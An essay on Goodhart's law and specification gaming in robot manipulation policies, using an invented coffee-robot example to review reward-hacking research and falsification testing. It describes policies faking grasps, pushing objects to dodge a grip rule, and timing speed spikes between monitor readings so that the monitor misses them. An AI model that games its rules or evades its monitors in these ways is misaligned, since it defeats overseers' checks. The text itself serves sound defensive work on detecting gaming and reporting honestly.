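A flawed score can still be worth optimising. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak effect, where over-optimising the score is useless for the goal, from a strong effect, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the score differs from the goal by an extreme amount.

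Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to cases where the error depends on the goal. They write the score as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. To model optimisation, they keep only cases in which $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$ and then raise $m$.

| Effect | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| None | The goal's average approaches its maximum, and the score stays correlated with the goal. |
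| Benign | The goal's average approaches its maximum, but the correlation fades to zero. |
| Weak | The goal's average stays below some level short of its maximum. |
| Strong | The goal's average falls to its minimum. |

If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal with mean zero, then for high thresholds

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m,$$

where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the discrepancy and $c$ their covariance. The 20 checkpoints had $a = b$ and $c = 0$, so the factor is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that $a$ is larger than $b$, which makes the factor positive and the effect benign. If the discrepancy varies more than the goal and tends to be large when the goal is low, the factor can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, it is $-0.25$, so selecting higher scores makes the robot worse. Engineers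 can't easily check which case they are in, because they cannot measure the goal directly.

Goodhart effects can also be strong when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In one example, large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal is low, and the goal's average shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{k-1}$, where $m$ is the threshold and $k$ describes the tail. With $k = 3$, doubling the threshold cuts the average to a quarter.

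A robustness score might have a heavy tail if a simulator sometimes produces huge margins for reasons unrelated to safety. Capping each scaled margin, for instance at 0.5, would remove the extreme values and the incentive to grip the cup with more than 12 newtons.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often a proxy turns harmful in small artificial problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell, which they call "common (albeit not universal)". In a two-state example, the fall came when the policy jumped to a different strategy, so a steady rise in safety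 may give little warning of a later fall.

The 19.3% rate is not an estimate for robots, because it comes from proxies that were wrong in random ways, whereas an incomplete safety specification omits particular harms. A different choice of random problems would probably also have given a different rate.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, a position paper on general-purpose AI, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. This is too pessimistic for the cup, since an engineer can find the 20 newtons by squeezing a few cups. The argument is more convincing for harms missing from the list, because nobody knows what to measure.

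### Neglect of whatever nobody measures

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes the more general claim that any optimised AI agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not measure. It adapts an economic model in which employers can measure only some of their workers' tasks.

In the model, the agent divides a limited budget of effort among several aspects of quality, and more effort brings diminishing returns. The designer gives aspect $i$ the weight $w_i$, but the agent behaves as if the weights were

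$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures aspect } i,\\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the aspect's weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour in place of the designer's real aims. Wang and Huang prove that overall quality is lower than under the best division of effort, and that no unmeasured aspect gets more effort than it would under that division.

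The loss may be small or large. Suppose the evaluation measures grip but not tilt, both matter equally, every $w_i$ and $r_i$ is 1, and quality is the square root of effort. With $\lambda = 0.5$, keeping the cup level gets 20% of the effort instead of 50%, and total quality falls by about 5%. With $\lambda = 0.9$, that share drops to 1%, and quality falls by about 23%. The proof does not give a value of $\lambda$ for any real robot.

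Wang and Huang also argue that the distortion grows as agents gain tools, because combinations of tools create new aspects of quality faster than evaluators can cover them. Pairs of household objects create a similar problem. But falling coverage alone does not make the loss grow. In the square-root example with $\lambda = 0.5$ and many equally important aspects, the loss is about 5% if the evaluation measures half of them, 3.5% if it measures a tenth and 0.5% if it measures a hundredth. The loss shrinks because an evaluation that measures very little draws little effort away from everything else.

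These results come from a model in which an agent divides up a budget of effort. No robot literally does this, but Wang and Huang only require that an agent behave as if it did. A policy whose skills all improve together may fit the model badly. The model also suggests a testable prediction that retraining should improve compliance with the rules it uses more than compliance with equally important rules it leaves out.

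### Holding formulas back

Engineers can run this test by holding back some formulas. Suppose they write the tilt rule but don't use it to retrain the policy, choose checkpoints or enforce safety at run time. Before retraining, 30% of runs break one of the original four rules and 20% break the tilt rule. If those rates fall to 1% and 4%, the robot has probably become better at handling cups in general. If they fall to 1% and 19%, the policy has learned the four rules and little else. This is specification overfitting, similar to a network memorising its training examples.

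Testing on held-out formulas is a good answer to the worry that retraining makes a clean result worthless. Nothing in the retraining loop pushed the policy to satisfy the held-out tilt rule, so few tilt violations are evidence about its general handling, much as a clean result is for a policy that was never retrained.

Holding out a rule that requires at least 7 newtons of grip would be useless if the policy was trained to use 8, because the policy would satisfy the rule automatically. Holding out a whole category, such as all the rules about releasing objects, gives a harder test. To avoid deploying a robot untrained on an important rule, engineers could train several versions, each without one category, and then train a final version on everything. The held-out scores would show how well the training method generalises, but they would not directly test the final version.

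Reusing the held-out rules weakens the evidence they provide. If the engineers see the 19% and adjust the training until it falls, the tilt rule has become another target. If a bad policy has a 10% chance of passing the held-out rules by luck, a team that tries ten such policies independently has a 65% chance that at least one passes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies to make the result more robust. Averaging reduces independent errors, but if every formula omits hot liquid, their average will too.

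Held-out formulas have the same limitation, because somebody had to think of them and the simulator had to record the states they use. They can show whether the robot also avoids harms similar to those on the list. Success on a held-out tilt rule is some evidence that the robot would follow a forgotten rule against setting the cup down too hard, but it is very little evidence about whether the robot would hand the coffee to a toddler.

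## Specification gaming by manipulation policies

Suppose the coffee robot often breaks the grip rule by holding the cup too weakly. Retraining may teach it to squeeze harder, or to push the cup along the counter with the back of a finger, since the rule applies only while the robot holds the cup. Either way, the violations stop. Pushing the cup is specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the stated rule or objective but defeats its purpose, and that training or selection favoured because it scores well.

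The original spill involved only an omission in the specification. The robot gained nothing by tilting the cup, because the run would have scored the same with the cup level. Pushing the cup, however, turns failing runs into passing ones, so training reinforces it.

A Goodhart effect can occur without a loophole. The robot that crushed the cup at 24 newtons gripped it firmly, as the rule was meant to ensure, but used too much force. Karwowski and colleagues instead define reward gaming as any unintended way of increasing the reward, and a Goodhart effect as the special case in which optimisation first helps and then harms. Limiting reward gaming to loopholes is more practical here because the two problems need different repairs. The crushed cup calls for an upper limit on a force that the monitor already reads, whereas the pushed cup calls for a rule that still applies when the robot isn't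 holding anything.

A policy can game a rule without representing it or intending to evade it. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries movements with some random variation, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. If a clumsy run happens to nudge the cup onto the table and passes, later runs will nudge it more often.

### A grasp that only looked like one

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies without a handwritten reward. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward, $R_1$ or $R_2$, such that

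$$P(\text{the judge prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

The policy then trained to maximise the predicted reward, while people kept comparing new clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a robot meant to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The post does not describe how the team discovered this. To fix the problem, the team added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

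The formula suggests why this can happen. If judges cannot tell a real grasp from a fake one, they choose each about half the time, and the network learns to give both the same reward. Training then tends to produce whichever behavior is easier, and holding a gripper in front of an object is much easier than grasping the object.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting human feedback only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. Continued feedback helps when the learned reward is out of date, but it does little about a fake grasp that the judges mistake for a real one.

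Newer systems often replace the human judge with a vision-language model. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robots that learn from such a model's estimates of their progress, compares perceived success with true success. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini provided the reward, training mostly failed through reward hacking: the robots raised the estimated progress without completing the task. Failures with the study's own specialised reward model more often came from a signal too flat or noisy to learn from.

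All the models repeatedly missed brief events, misjudged objects that were only partly in view, and gave moderate progress scores when things merely looked right, such as when an object was close to its target or lined up with it. People who were fooled by the faked grasp of 2017 made a similar mistake. A safety monitor that uses a vision-language model to judge whether a cup is "held" or "on the table" is likely to make the same errors.

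### The flipped brick

A reward can have loopholes even when a program computes it from the exact state of the simulation. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, because random movements almost never stack two bricks, so the group added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick.

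The program inferred a grasp from the brick's height instead of detecting it directly, assuming that a brick at least 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper. While designing these rewards, the group found that one policy had learned to flip the brick over, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. The paper does not identify the point, but if it was on the underside, for instance, flipping the brick would have raised that point without lifting the brick. The group included this behavior in a video of failures.

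Another failure in the video looks similar but probably has a different cause. The arm held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the published values, the arm earns 0.25 per step for a grasp and 1 per step for a finished stack, in a run of 150 steps. If it grasps the brick at step 30 and holds it to the end, it earns about 30, compared with about 105 if it finishes the stack at step 50. With these values, the arm would therefore be stuck in a lower-scoring behavior rather than exploiting the reward.

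The flipped brick is the case most similar to a safety formula, because predicates such as "held" and "on the table" also use a few measurements as a proxy for a physical fact.

### Pushing instead of picking up

*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that had already been trained on demonstrations. The reward depended only on whether the run succeeded. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the robot grasping the can, carrying it and setting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can into position instead. It did the same in tasks that required placing one object to the left or right of another. None of the demonstrations contained this behaviour, which the paper calls "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut.

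The paper presents pushing as a success, a more efficient solution that the policy discovered by itself. It compares this to the "Aha Moment" reported for the language model DeepSeek-R1, which also acquired new behaviour through reinforcement learning. The policy was free to find pushing because it was rewarded for the outcome; a reward that prescribed each step would have discouraged it. Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, although the paper's discussion of pushcut doesn't report how many runs involved pushing.

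This favourable reading is reasonable for the can. The objective was to get the can beside the pot, and most people who asked for that would accept a push. But if the demonstrators lifted the can to protect an open drink or to avoid sweeping other things off the table, rather than just out of habit, then pushing it counts as gaming, because it satisfies the success check while defeating the purpose of lifting.

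Even harmless pushing can distort a safety test. If a policy switched from carrying objects to pushing them, *SafeManip*'s checks on grasps and releases would apply less often, and its results on those checks would cover only the runs in which it still picked objects up.

*SimpleVLA-RL* also shows a limit on gaming. A model that had seen no demonstrations of the tasks never succeeded during reinforcement learning, so every run earned zero reward and its success rate stayed at 0% on all five tasks tested. Training can only reinforce a loophole that the policy already finds occasionally by chance. Pushing is easy to find this way, because a failed grasp often nudges the object.

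### How the coffee robot could game its formulas

The cases so far involve rewards rather than temporal-logic formulas, but a formula's robustness can serve as a reward. The coffee robot's four rules have several loopholes. The examples below follow from the formulas, not from an experiment.

A motionless robot never hits anything, exceeds the speed limit or loosens its grip. If it stands 20 cm from the nearest obstacle, its scaled margins are 3 for clearance and 1 for speed, and the grip rule never applies. Without the delivery rule, its overall score is 1, compared with 0.24 for the robot that completed the task. With the delivery rule, falsification finds a violation in the first simulation. Engineers who treat delivery as performance and leave it out of the safety list would get a clean result. Reporting task completion next to the safety result would expose the problem, as would counting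 the runs without contact, as *MANIGUARD* does.

**Touching the table.** The delivery rule, $\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}(\text{cup on table})$, requires the cup to be on the table at just one moment. If the predicate only tests for contact, the robot can lower the cup until it touches the table and never let go. Training may well favour this, because releasing a full cup without knocking it is difficult. Falsification wouldn't notice. A stricter rule would:

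$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\mathbf{G}\,(\text{cup on table} \wedge \neg\,\text{held}).$$

Within 30 seconds, the cup must be on the table and out of the gripper, and it must stay that way until the recording ends.

**Pushing the cup.** Suppose the counter adjoins the table at the same height, and the monitor counts the cup as held when both fingers touch it. A 7-newton grip scores $(7-8)/8 = -0.125$ on the grip rule. If the robot pushes the cup with one finger, "held" is false throughout, and the rule scores $+\infty$ under the convention for yes-or-no predicates. No grip, however good, can match that. The arm keeps its distance from obstacles, the gripper stays below the speed limit and the cup arrives on time, so falsification reports no violation. The engineers could add a rule that the cup may move only while the robot holds it:

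$$\varphi_6 = \mathbf{G}\,(\text{cup speed} > 1\text{ cm/s} \rightarrow \text{held}).$$

The specification would have to allow about half a second after each release for the cup to settle. Reporting how many runs triggered the grip rule would also help. If the robot delivered 10,000 cups but held only 400 of them, readers would need to know how the other 9,600 reached the table.

**Slowing down for the monitor.** Many VLAs output a batch of movements at a time. The policy in *SimpleVLA-RL* produced batches of 25 on the tasks with cans and pots. Suppose a batch takes half a second and the monitor reads the gripper's speed only when a new batch begins. If the gripper moves at 0.4 metres per second at the start of each batch, speeds up steadily to 1.2 halfway through and then slows back down to 0.4, every reading is below the limit of 0.5. A policy that scores better for fast deliveries could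 learn this pattern, and falsification would miss it because it uses the same readings. The recorded positions would reveal the speeding, since the gripper travels 40 cm in half a second, an average of 0.8 metres per second. Recording the speed at every simulation step would also reveal it.

Each repair closes one loophole but may leave others. Karwowski and colleagues cite a proof that, in any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy reward is guaranteed to be unhackable. This means that no amount of patching will let engineers certify a reward as free of loopholes in general, though it doesn't establish that a particular training run will find an exploit.

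### Why the search doesn't expose gaming

A falsification search looks like a natural opponent for a policy that games its rules, since it tries to make the policy fail. But it measures failure with the same formulas. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $M_\theta(x)$ for its run from starting situation $x$, then retraining and searching solve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\rho(\varphi, M_\theta(x))\bigr] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_x \; \rho(\varphi, M_\theta(x)).$$

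Policy training maximizes the robustness $\rho$ and the falsification search minimizes it, but both use the same function. If the policy exploits a loophole in the specification $\varphi$, it gets a high score, and the search can't detect the problem because it relies only on $\rho$.

The search may even favour runs in which the robot doesn't game the specification. Suppose the robot picks up cups in the middle of the counter with a 9-newton grip, which scores 0.125, and pushes cups near the wall. If the speed margin is 0.24 everywhere and the clearance margin is larger, runs in the middle score 0.125 overall and runs near the wall score 0.24. An optimiser looking for low scores will therefore concentrate its runs in the middle. Random search would try both areas equally, but the monitor would still pass every push.

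Repeated retraining can make this worse. When a search finds a spot where the robot grips too weakly, retraining teaches the robot to push the cup from there instead, and the next search finds no violation there. The engineers see one fewer violation after each round, while the robot pushes more cups.

Sometimes the search exposes gaming by accident. If there is a gap between the counter and the table, a pushed cup may fall into it and break the delivery rule. An engineer who replays the run will see the pushing. The search exposes gaming this way only if the loophole leads to a violation that the specification lists, and if somebody watches the replay before feeding the run back into training.

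A more reliable approach is to compute "held" in two ways and search for runs where the results disagree. The monitor could check whether both fingers touch the cup and, separately, whether the cup moves with the gripper. These checks usually agree, but when the robot pushes the cup with one finger, only the second is satisfied. A search that maximises the time for which they disagree would therefore favour these runs. The engineers would have to suspect that "held" might be unreliable, but they wouldn't have to think of pushing. The approach fails if both checks share a mistake, as they might if a single camera supplied all the measurements.

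### Can a policy trained by imitation game the rules?

Many VLAs learn only by imitating demonstrations. Such a policy cannot game the safety formulas if they serve only as a final test, because nothing trained it to satisfy them.

Loopholes still matter when a policy learns by imitation. If some demonstrators pushed the cup because it was quicker, the policy will push it too, and the grip rule will pass those runs just as it would if the policy had gamed the specification. Such runs should be less common, though, because imitation training doesn't search for loopholes.

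Training often continues beyond imitation, and teams have a strong incentive to add reinforcement learning. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, a policy trained on only one demonstration per task completed 48.9% of the LIBERO tasks, and reinforcement learning raised this to 96.9%. The reward was task success, but if a team added safety formulas to it, training would also optimize the policy to satisfy those formulas.

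Filtering demonstrations by the formulas also favours the loophole, even without reinforcement learning. Suppose 900 of 1,000 demonstrations carry the cup and 100 push it, and 30% of the carries break the grip rule. Discarding the violations leaves 630 carries and 100 pushes, so the share of pushes rises from 10% to about 14%. If the engineers train a policy on the remaining demonstrations, filter its runs in the same way and repeat, the share reaches about 80% after ten rounds of filtering, assuming the carries keep failing at the same rate. In practice, filtering removes the carries with weak grips, so the policy's carries should improve and slow the drift.

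Imitation can also produce behaviour that resembles gaming without any such selection. Maier and colleagues distinguish an objective that fails to capture what its developer wanted from a model that learns the wrong pattern from limited data. They mention an image model that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and could fail when an insect appeared elsewhere. Similarly, suppose demonstrators move a robot arm slowly inside a taped-off area where the laboratory measures speed, and faster elsewhere. The policy may learn to slow down when it sees the tape. It would pass every speed test in that area and every search in a simulated copy of it, but carry hot coffee too fast through a kitchen with no tape.

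## What a clean falsification result can honestly claim

Suppose the engineers have added the tilt rule to the original four formulas, and 10,000 simulated deliveries by the coffee robot turn up no violation. That result is worth telling a buyer about. To avoid overstating it, the manufacturer's engineers can list everything it depends on.

| Part of the claim | Coffee robot (invented example) |
|---|---|
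| Policy | version 2.3, with a checksum of its weights |
| Simulator | version number and physics settings |
| Situations searched | one size of cup, anywhere on the counter; up to three obstacles; nobody in the room; always the same instruction |
| Listed formulas | clearance, speed, grip, tilt and delivery, with their thresholds |
| Method and budget | 3,000 random runs, then 7,000 chosen by an optimiser |
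| Outcome | no violation; lowest robustness 0.24; the robot held the cup in every run |
| Hazards considered but left out | splashes, crushed cups, children and pets, anything after the recording ends |
| Use in training | the team retrained the policy on clearance, speed and grip, but not on tilt |

A salesperson could shorten this in two ways.

- **Overstated:** "Our robot has passed 10,000 safety tests and is safe to serve coffee in your home."
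- **Defensible:** "In 10,000 simulated deliveries, version 2.3 broke none of our five rules. We retrained it on three of them, and we did not test for splashes, crushed cups or children in the room."

The defensible version will probably sell fewer robots, but a buyer with a toddler can tell from it that nobody tested what happens when a toddler walks in. The overstated version omits this gap and also makes 10,000 checks of the same five rules sound like 10,000 different tests.

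The table includes a row on training because the policy was retrained on three rules but not on the tilt formula, so its clean record on tilt is better evidence of careful handling than its record on those three.

### An example of scoped reporting

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests what VLAs do when they have no task. It runs six policies in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, from the same 200 starting states, and changes only the instruction. The robot should hold still when the instruction is empty. A run counts as a "non-start" only if the robot completes no task, its fingers touch no object or fixture, and its gripper stays within 5 cm of its starting position.

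All six policies moved in every run. Five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of runs, and a version of GR00T N1.7 turned on the stove in 45 of its 200 runs. The two GR00T policies that were given impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese", still moved.

Jang and colleagues say that they did not measure harm, even though few owners want a robot that turns on the stove unasked, and that they do not claim any of their three remedies makes a robot safe. They also say that all the results come from one kitchen layout in simulation. They identify the source of each policy, with the exact revision for four of the six. They report intervals even for counts of zero. For example, 0 non-starts in 200 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%. They also disclose that they did some of the analysis after seeing the results.

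Some of their findings show why a claim about the coffee robot needs so much detail. To teach GR00T to hold still, they fine-tuned it three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. On inputs that specified no task, one policy held still in 87.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the input. The other two held still in 1% to 57% and 25% to 81% of runs. A clean result for one trained network is therefore weak evidence about another network trained the same way.

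The search should also vary the instruction. If the coffee robot always receives a valid instruction in simulation, the search never tests what happens when speech recognition returns nothing. Jang and colleagues recommend reporting the text that the policy actually receives, because software may change the instruction before it arrives. One framework, for example, replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task."

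The choice of what to count also matters. With an empty instruction, the retrained GR00T policy completed one of the ten tasks in 63% of runs, but it completed the task officially assigned to the starting state in only 6.5%. The lower figure alone would suggest that the policy rarely did anything.

### How much a clean search supports the listed part

The coffee robot's 7,000 optimised runs and 3,000 random runs support different claims. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) describes falsification as a best-effort method whose lack of guarantees is a major obstacle to using it in certification. The optimiser's runs cluster wherever earlier scores were low, so their number alone does not give an upper bound on the violation rate. They are still worth reporting, together with the lowest score, because passing a targeted search for violations is a better sign than never having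 been through one.

Part-X is an algorithm that estimates what a search may have missed. It uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict robustness at an untested starting situation and also give the uncertainty of the prediction. If the prediction at $x$ is $\hat Y(x)$ with standard deviation $s(x)$, the model's probability of a violation there is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\hat Y(x)}{s(x)}\right),$$

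where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predicted robustness of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a probability of about 2%. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the probability is about 16%.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Treat the whole region as one box. Simulate some starting situations spread across it, then more where the model expects low robustness.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results from that box.
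3. If even a pessimistic estimate of the lowest robustness in the box is above zero, classify the box as satisfying the formula. If even an optimistic estimate of the highest is below zero, classify it as violating.
4. If neither applies, cut the box in two and repeat with each half. Stop when the budget runs out or the remaining boxes reach a minimum size.

Part-X still runs some simulations in classified boxes and reopens a box if new results contradict its classification. At the end, it reports where violations may lie and estimates the violating volume, the share of the region in which the policy breaks the formula. It can also analyse runs that another tool selected, so the coffee robot's engineers could apply it to the searches they have already done.

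Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 with a system that steers the aircraft away from the ground. The formula required the altitude to stay above zero for 15 seconds, and the search varied the initial roll, pitch and yaw. For each initial altitude, they ran Part-X 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations each time, and compared the results with those from 250,000 uniformly random simulations.

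| Initial altitude (feet) | Part-X repetitions that found a violation | Did random simulation find one? | Part-X's estimate of the violating volume | Lowest robustness in the Part-X runs (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | yes | 0.069% | −38.5 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 of 50 | yes | 0.00049% | −0.45 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | no | 0.00033% | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | no | 0.00031% | +0.06 |
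| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | no | 0.0000004% | +11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | no | 0 | +61.7 |

At 2,338.4 feet, random simulation gave a clean result after 250,000 runs even though the aircraft can hit the ground. The violation was very rare, and the simulated altitude fell only about a centimetre below zero. A team that ran Part-X just once would probably have missed it too.

At 2,350 feet, the interval around the estimated volume includes zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call this inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The estimates may be too cautious near the boundary. The lowest robustness in the table rises by about as much as the initial altitude, which suggests that violations stop at roughly 2,338.44 feet, yet the estimated volume barely changes between 2,338.4 and 2,338.5 feet.

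Applying Part-X to a robot policy is harder. Its error analysis assumes that the parameters of the Gaussian processes are known and that robustness varies smoothly within each of several subregions. It also assumes the same starting state always produces the same run, but many VLAs use random noise to generate their actions. When Jang and colleagues gave the GR00T policies an empty instruction and changed only this noise, the outcome from a given starting state stayed the same in 47% to 65% of cases.

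The search also becomes harder as the number of variables grows. The F-16 search had three variables, and halving the range of each gives eight boxes. Doing the same with 30 variables, which is not many for a cluttered kitchen, gives more than a billion. Part-X avoids unnecessary cuts, but Pedrielli and colleagues leave random systems and larger numbers of variables to future work.

Random sampling needs no model of robustness. If a fraction $p$ of all runs violate a formula, $n$ independent random runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest violation rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

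$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For the coffee robot's 3,000 random runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, that many runs would include at least one violation more than 95% of the time. In the F-16 test at 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.0012%, and Part-X's estimate of 0.00033% is below it. Violations were therefore probably rarer than 0.0012%, but it would have been false to claim that there were none.

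The bound depends on how the engineers sample the runs. If they sample cup positions evenly across the counter, the robot could fail every time the cup is on a patch covering a thousandth of the counter, and the 0.1% bound would still hold. But a family that always leaves its cup on that patch would see a failure with every coffee. Likewise, Part-X's volume equals a probability only if every starting situation is equally likely.

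The runs also have to be independent. The 200 starting states in the study by Jang and colleagues came from ten tasks, with 20 states each, and runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. In the extreme case, if all 20 runs of each task always had the same outcome, there would be only ten independent observations, and the 95% bound after a clean result would be 26% instead of 1.5%.

The test count restarts when the policy is retrained. A team that retests often enough may pass by luck, so the claim should include the number of attempts.

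### Adding the harms that no formula mentions

The 0.1% bound covers only violations of the five formulas. To bound harm in general, people also have to examine runs that passed. A harmful run either violates a listed formula or does not, so in the earlier notation, with $H$ for harmful runs and $V$ for runs that violate a listed formula,

$$P(H) \le P(V) + P(H \setminus V).$$

Suppose people watch 300 of the clean runs, drawn at random, and find no harm. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 1% on harm among clean runs, and therefore on $P(H \setminus V)$ as well. The total is

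$$0.1\% + 1\% = 1.1\%.$$

Each of the two bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the joint confidence is at least 90%. To reach 95% joint confidence, the engineers can calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence, which replaces $3/n$ with about $3.7/n$ and raises the total to about 1.35%.

Most of the 1.1% comes from the 300 runs that people watched. Ten times as many random simulations would only lower the total to 1.01%, while ten times as many watched runs would lower it to 0.2%. At 30 seconds per run, watching 3,000 runs takes 25 hours, which seems reasonable for a product that will handle hot drinks in people's homes.

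The formulas are needed because people can't see from a video that a grip is too weak or that a gripper is moving slightly too fast. With the formulas in place, the reviewers only need to notice harms that the monitor misses. If they could recognise every harm, they could bound the total harm rate at 1% with 95% confidence without the formulas, because all 3,000 random runs were clean and the 300 that people watched are therefore also a random sample of all runs.

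Reviewers will miss some of the harmful runs they watch. If they spot 80% of them, the 1% bound becomes $1\%/0.8 = 1.25\%$, and if they spot half, it becomes 2%. The engineers can estimate the fraction spotted by mixing in some runs with known harms without telling the reviewers.

The 1.1% bound holds only if both the 3,000 runs and the 300 are drawn at random. Runs that a search chose for their low robustness do not count towards the 3,000, and the 300 cannot be chosen for looking interesting. Watching interesting runs is still a good way to find unlisted harm, but finding none that way does not establish the bound.

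The harm must also be visible in the recording, so the bound excludes splashes if the simulator doesn't model liquid, and any harm that happens after the recording ends. We can therefore claim with 90% confidence that at most 1.1% of simulated deliveries drawn this way involve a violation of the five rules or a harm that a viewer could have seen.

That is still a weak assurance for daily use. At ten deliveries a day, or 3,650 a year, a rate of 1.1% would mean about 40 harmful deliveries a year. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test doesn't show this. To bound unlisted harm alone at one harmful delivery a year, people would have to watch about 11,000 clean runs and find none.

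### Testing the list itself

Ordinary runs may reveal little about the list if the policy rarely does harm, so the engineers need recordings of harmful runs to test the list directly. They could ask a nurse, a parent and a café worker, none of whom has seen the formulas, to write 20 scenarios in which a robot harms somebody or something while delivering coffee. An engineer would then steer the simulated arm through each scenario, and the monitor would score the recordings.

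If the monitor flags 13 of the 20, the list detects 65% of the seeded set. This doesn't estimate the share of all harmful runs it would detect, because people tend to think of vivid accidents first and the engineer can only stage what the simulator represents. If 12 of the 20 scenarios are collisions, the score mostly reflects the clearance rule. Even if the 20 were a random sample of some larger set of harms, 13 detections would be compatible with a detection rate from about 41% to 85%.

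The seven misses are more useful than the percentage. Each suggests a new formula or shows that the simulator lacks a quantity a formula would need. After using the misses to extend the list, the engineers need new scenarios from people who did not help write the first set.

If two groups list hazards separately, the overlap between their lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are still missing. If each group names 20 and they have 8 in common, they have found 32 between them. A method ecologists use to estimate animal populations would put the total at $20 \times 20 / 8 = 50$, which leaves about 18 missing. This estimate is probably too low, because both groups will tend to name the obvious hazards.

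Hardware engineers have a similar problem. They can prove that a circuit satisfies every property on a list, but the list may be incomplete. *Have I Written Enough Properties?* (Katz, Grumberg and Geist, 1999) compares what the specification permits with what the circuit can do. A state that the specification permits but the circuit never reaches may point to a missing property.

One of their examples is an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared resource. After they removed part of the specification, a modified circuit still passed the check. But in their comparison they found a permitted state in which both devices had access at once, which showed that the rule against simultaneous access was missing.

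The same comparison could have exposed the gap in the coffee robot's original list. The four formulas allowed the robot to carry the cup tilted at 50 degrees, so if the policy normally kept it nearly level, tilt would have appeared among the differences even before any spill. But the formulas also leave out irrelevant details, such as the colour of the wall. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are naturally incomplete and that somebody has to filter out many irrelevant differences.

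*Coverage metrics for temporal logic model checking* studies another approach, which changes the system and checks whether the change affects the proof. More simply, robot engineers could take a recording of a clean run, change one quantity, such as the tilt from 5 to 50 degrees, and score the run again. If no such change alters a verdict, no formula covers that quantity. The test needs no new simulations, so the engineers could apply it to every recorded quantity in an afternoon.

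Claessen (2007), in *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists*, looks for "forgotten cases", where the properties leave some output unconstrained at some moment. The analysis does not depend on the design, so a robotics team could do something similar before it has a policy to test. Engineers can also mark cases they meant to leave open, which separates deliberate gaps from oversights. For the coffee robot, the deliberate gaps would go in the table's row for hazards left out.

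These methods work well for circuits because a circuit has a fixed set of signals. In a kitchen, they can show that no formula uses the recorded tilt, but not that the simulator should have recorded liquid. Seeded scenarios can show this, because the café worker will ask for a splash and the engineer will find that the simulator cannot produce one.

### What safety standards ask about unknown hazards

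ISO 21448, a 2022 safety standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs because a function is inadequate for a situation, even though nothing has broken. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers must evaluate the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones, and keep watching for new ones after the vehicle is in use.

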